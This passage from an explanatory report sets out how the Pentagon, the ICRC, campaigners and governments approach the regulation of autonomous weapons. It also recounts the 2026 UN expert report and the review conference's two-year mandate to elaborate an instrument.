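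### What the Pentagon exempts from senior review

Directive 3000.09 exempts a short list of uses from the senior reviews, and the list closely matches the features in the table. Besides purely semi-autonomous weapons, it covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle manually. These weapons may select only materiel (equipment) as targets, not people. Phalanx and Aegis fit this description. Trophy presumably does too, if the ability to switch it off after a bad shot counts as supervision.

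The 2023 version added supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels to the exemption. The reason for the exemption is weaker here, because waiting for approval to fire can kill sailors on a crewed ship but may lead only to the loss of an uncrewed boat. The wording also doesn't clearly require the attacking equipment to be uncrewed, so a supervised robot boat that fired at a crewed aircraft might be exempt from the reviews. The directive also exempts weapons, such as jammers, that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

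A new Harpy would need both rounds of review, because it attacks instead of defending and may have no supervisor, but it could still be approved. Under the current directive, the Pentagon treats local defence as generally acceptable and considers most other autonomous weapons case by case. President Trump's order to rewrite the directive could change that.

### The Red Cross's bans and limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, doesn't want to ban all autonomous weapons. One of its directors, Cordula Droege, said so in November, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). She wants a treaty with specific prohibitions, above all against machines that target human beings.

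The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives practical reasons for that red line. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon that targets people wouldn't risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also expects such weapons to spread to police, who may use force only when absolutely necessary, and to armed groups and criminals.

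Its proposed ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines but not anti-vehicle mines. That treaty is an encouraging precedent because most countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack.

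The ICRC would also ban weapons whose users can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, and not things that are military only because of their use or location. The ICRC's example is a bus that carries soldiers but returns to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes.

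Under these rules, Phalanx, Trophy and the drone interceptors could stay in use, Harpy probably could if it reliably recognised military radars, and the retrained car hunter would be illegal. That matches most people's reactions fairly well. The rules don't settle the case of the radar beside the hospital, because the radar is military by nature. Ordinary law would still have to protect the patients.

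The limit would rule out some attacks that are now lawful. An autonomous weapon couldn't attack a civilian lorry that soldiers were using to carry ammunition, even on a road that every civilian had left. An army facing heavy jamming would have to let the lorry go or find a way for a person to select it. An army would lose more from the ban on targeting people, because soldiers on foot are common targets at the front in Ukraine. Both rules give up some military advantage so that a commander can follow them without knowing who is inside a vehicle. That seems worthwhile where civilians are present, but it seems a real sacrifice in areas they have left.

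### Campaigners for a treaty

Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots broadly agree with the ICRC that a treaty should prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), they list the risks as unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and less accountability when something goes wrong. They asked governments to start negotiations with a one-year deadline, before armies come to depend on these weapons.

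The point about timing is good, because an army that has built its plans around a weapon and let its operators go has much more to lose from a ban. Accountability is less clear-cut. A commander who sends the retrained drones into an area full of civilian cars has made a reckless decision, and a court could say so. Blame is harder to assign when the commander took reasonable care and a hidden fault caused the attack, but courts have the same trouble with ordinary weapons that malfunction.

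### Those who think existing law is enough

Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He also claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm in war, but gave no figures.

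Turkey went further and said the experts' work shouldn't be a step towards a binding treaty. It also asked for the record to reflect its view that human control doesn't mean constant, direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use, according to another United Nations transcript. That view fairly describes how Phalanx works, and the ICRC's proposals don't require constant control either.

The disagreement is partly about which kind of rule works best. Existing law requires a commander to distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions and avoid excessive harm. A careful commander who followed it would never send an autonomous weapon to hunt for cars among civilian traffic, but a careless one could claim that the software seemed good enough, and nobody could prove otherwise until people had died. A ban on autonomous attacks on cars, buses and lorries would rule out such a mission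 in advance, but it would also stop the careful commander from using an autonomous weapon against an ammunition lorry on an empty road. People who trust their own army's judgment will tend to prefer the existing law, and those who worry about other armies' judgment have a reason to want the stricter rule.

The argument that autonomy can spare civilians has some support outside the governments that oppose a treaty. In a resolution that otherwise expresses concern about autonomous weapons, the UN General Assembly accepts that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances". An uncrewed weapon can delay firing to check a target again, since only the machine is at risk. Software could also call off an attack when a bus drives into view.

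These are real possibilities, but an army can have software that refuses a bad target without letting software choose the targets. Some accepted uses have a good record, but it comes from shooting at missiles and grenades, so it is little evidence of whether a machine can tell a soldier's car from a taxi. To show that autonomy spares civilians when it has to make that kind of distinction, somebody would have to compare human and machine target selection in similar places, against an enemy trying to deceive both. The governments that make the claim haven't published such a comparison. If they did, and the machines did better, the ICRC's limit on targets would be much harder to defend.

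### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons officially adopted its final report on 4 September, after meeting for 30 days over three years. Any of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could take part, and any could have blocked the report. The chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft in 2024, which the delegates revised until nobody objected.

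The report sets out "elements of an instrument", passages that could go into a treaty or something weaker. According to in den Bosch's summary, the elements define lethal autonomous weapons, confirm that the laws of war apply, and require control and human judgment to comply with those laws. They also list measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, cover responsibility, and require that users be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances.

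Just before the group adopted the definition, In den Bosch also explained how to read it. It applies to a system based on what the system can do, whatever its makers intended, so a gun meant for defence can still fall under it. Like the Pentagon, he distinguished between a particular formation that a person has picked and a type of vehicle. This puts terminal guidance outside the definition and Harpy inside it, though falling inside doesn't make a weapon illegal.

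In the last week of talks, Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes that weakened the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The group removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the scope from international law in general to the laws of war, which matters for weapons that police might use. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

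The deletion of "reliability" matters most for testing. In August the ICRC had called the July draft's requirements on testing and reliability essential, including tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". Commanders can't lawfully use a weapon whose effects they can't predict, so existing law still requires some testing. But without the word, negotiators have less basis in the text for asking how reliable a weapon must be.

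Earlier drafts, including the one from December 2025, limited targets to objects that are military by nature, but that limit was gone by July. The group never agreed to a ban on targeting people either. So governments that in practice use automatic fire mainly against missiles and grenades wouldn't promise to limit it to those targets. The consensus text doesn't show their reasons, but some probably want to keep other uses open, and others may fear accepting limits that a rival doesn't.

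Even so, 76 states now supported moving to negotiations. Seventy of them were among the convention's 128 parties. That is a majority, but the convention makes decisions by consensus.

### What the review conference did with it

The parties met again in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for the review conference held every five years. The ICRC wanted binding rules drafted within a year. WFTV reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations.

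After talking all night, the delegates settled for a two-year mandate to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) explains that the expert group will develop the instrument and recommend its legal form. It could be a binding protocol or a document with no legal force.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. They were comparing it with different things. The experts previously had to collect elements for an instrument and now have to write one, which is progress. But António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and the new mandate doesn't commit states to negotiating one.

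*Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report by Antena 3 based on the Guardian's, says diplomats accused Russia of stalling from the first day. They thought the Americans had tried in good faith to find wording everyone could accept, though the United States also resisted a binding treaty. The report lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also says that European and NATO states were willing to accept a new protocol, which seems to conflict with that list. Perhaps several governments preferred a non-binding agreement but wouldn't block a treaty.

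The number of states in support also depends on what they are asked. In October, 163 states voted for a General Assembly resolution that, according to the ICRC, calls for negotiating an instrument. About 100 arrived in Geneva wanting binding rules quickly. States can more easily vote for a resolution that binds nobody than accept limits on their own weapons, so the smaller number is probably the better guide to how many would sign a treaty.

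Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, so that no single country could veto a treaty. Governments did this in 2008 to ban cluster munitions, after talks under the convention had stalled. Such a treaty could be stricter and come sooner, and it might make some weapons disreputable even among states that stayed out. But Russia, Israel and the United States would probably not join, so it would do little to reassure a government that keeps humans in the loop only if its rivals do.
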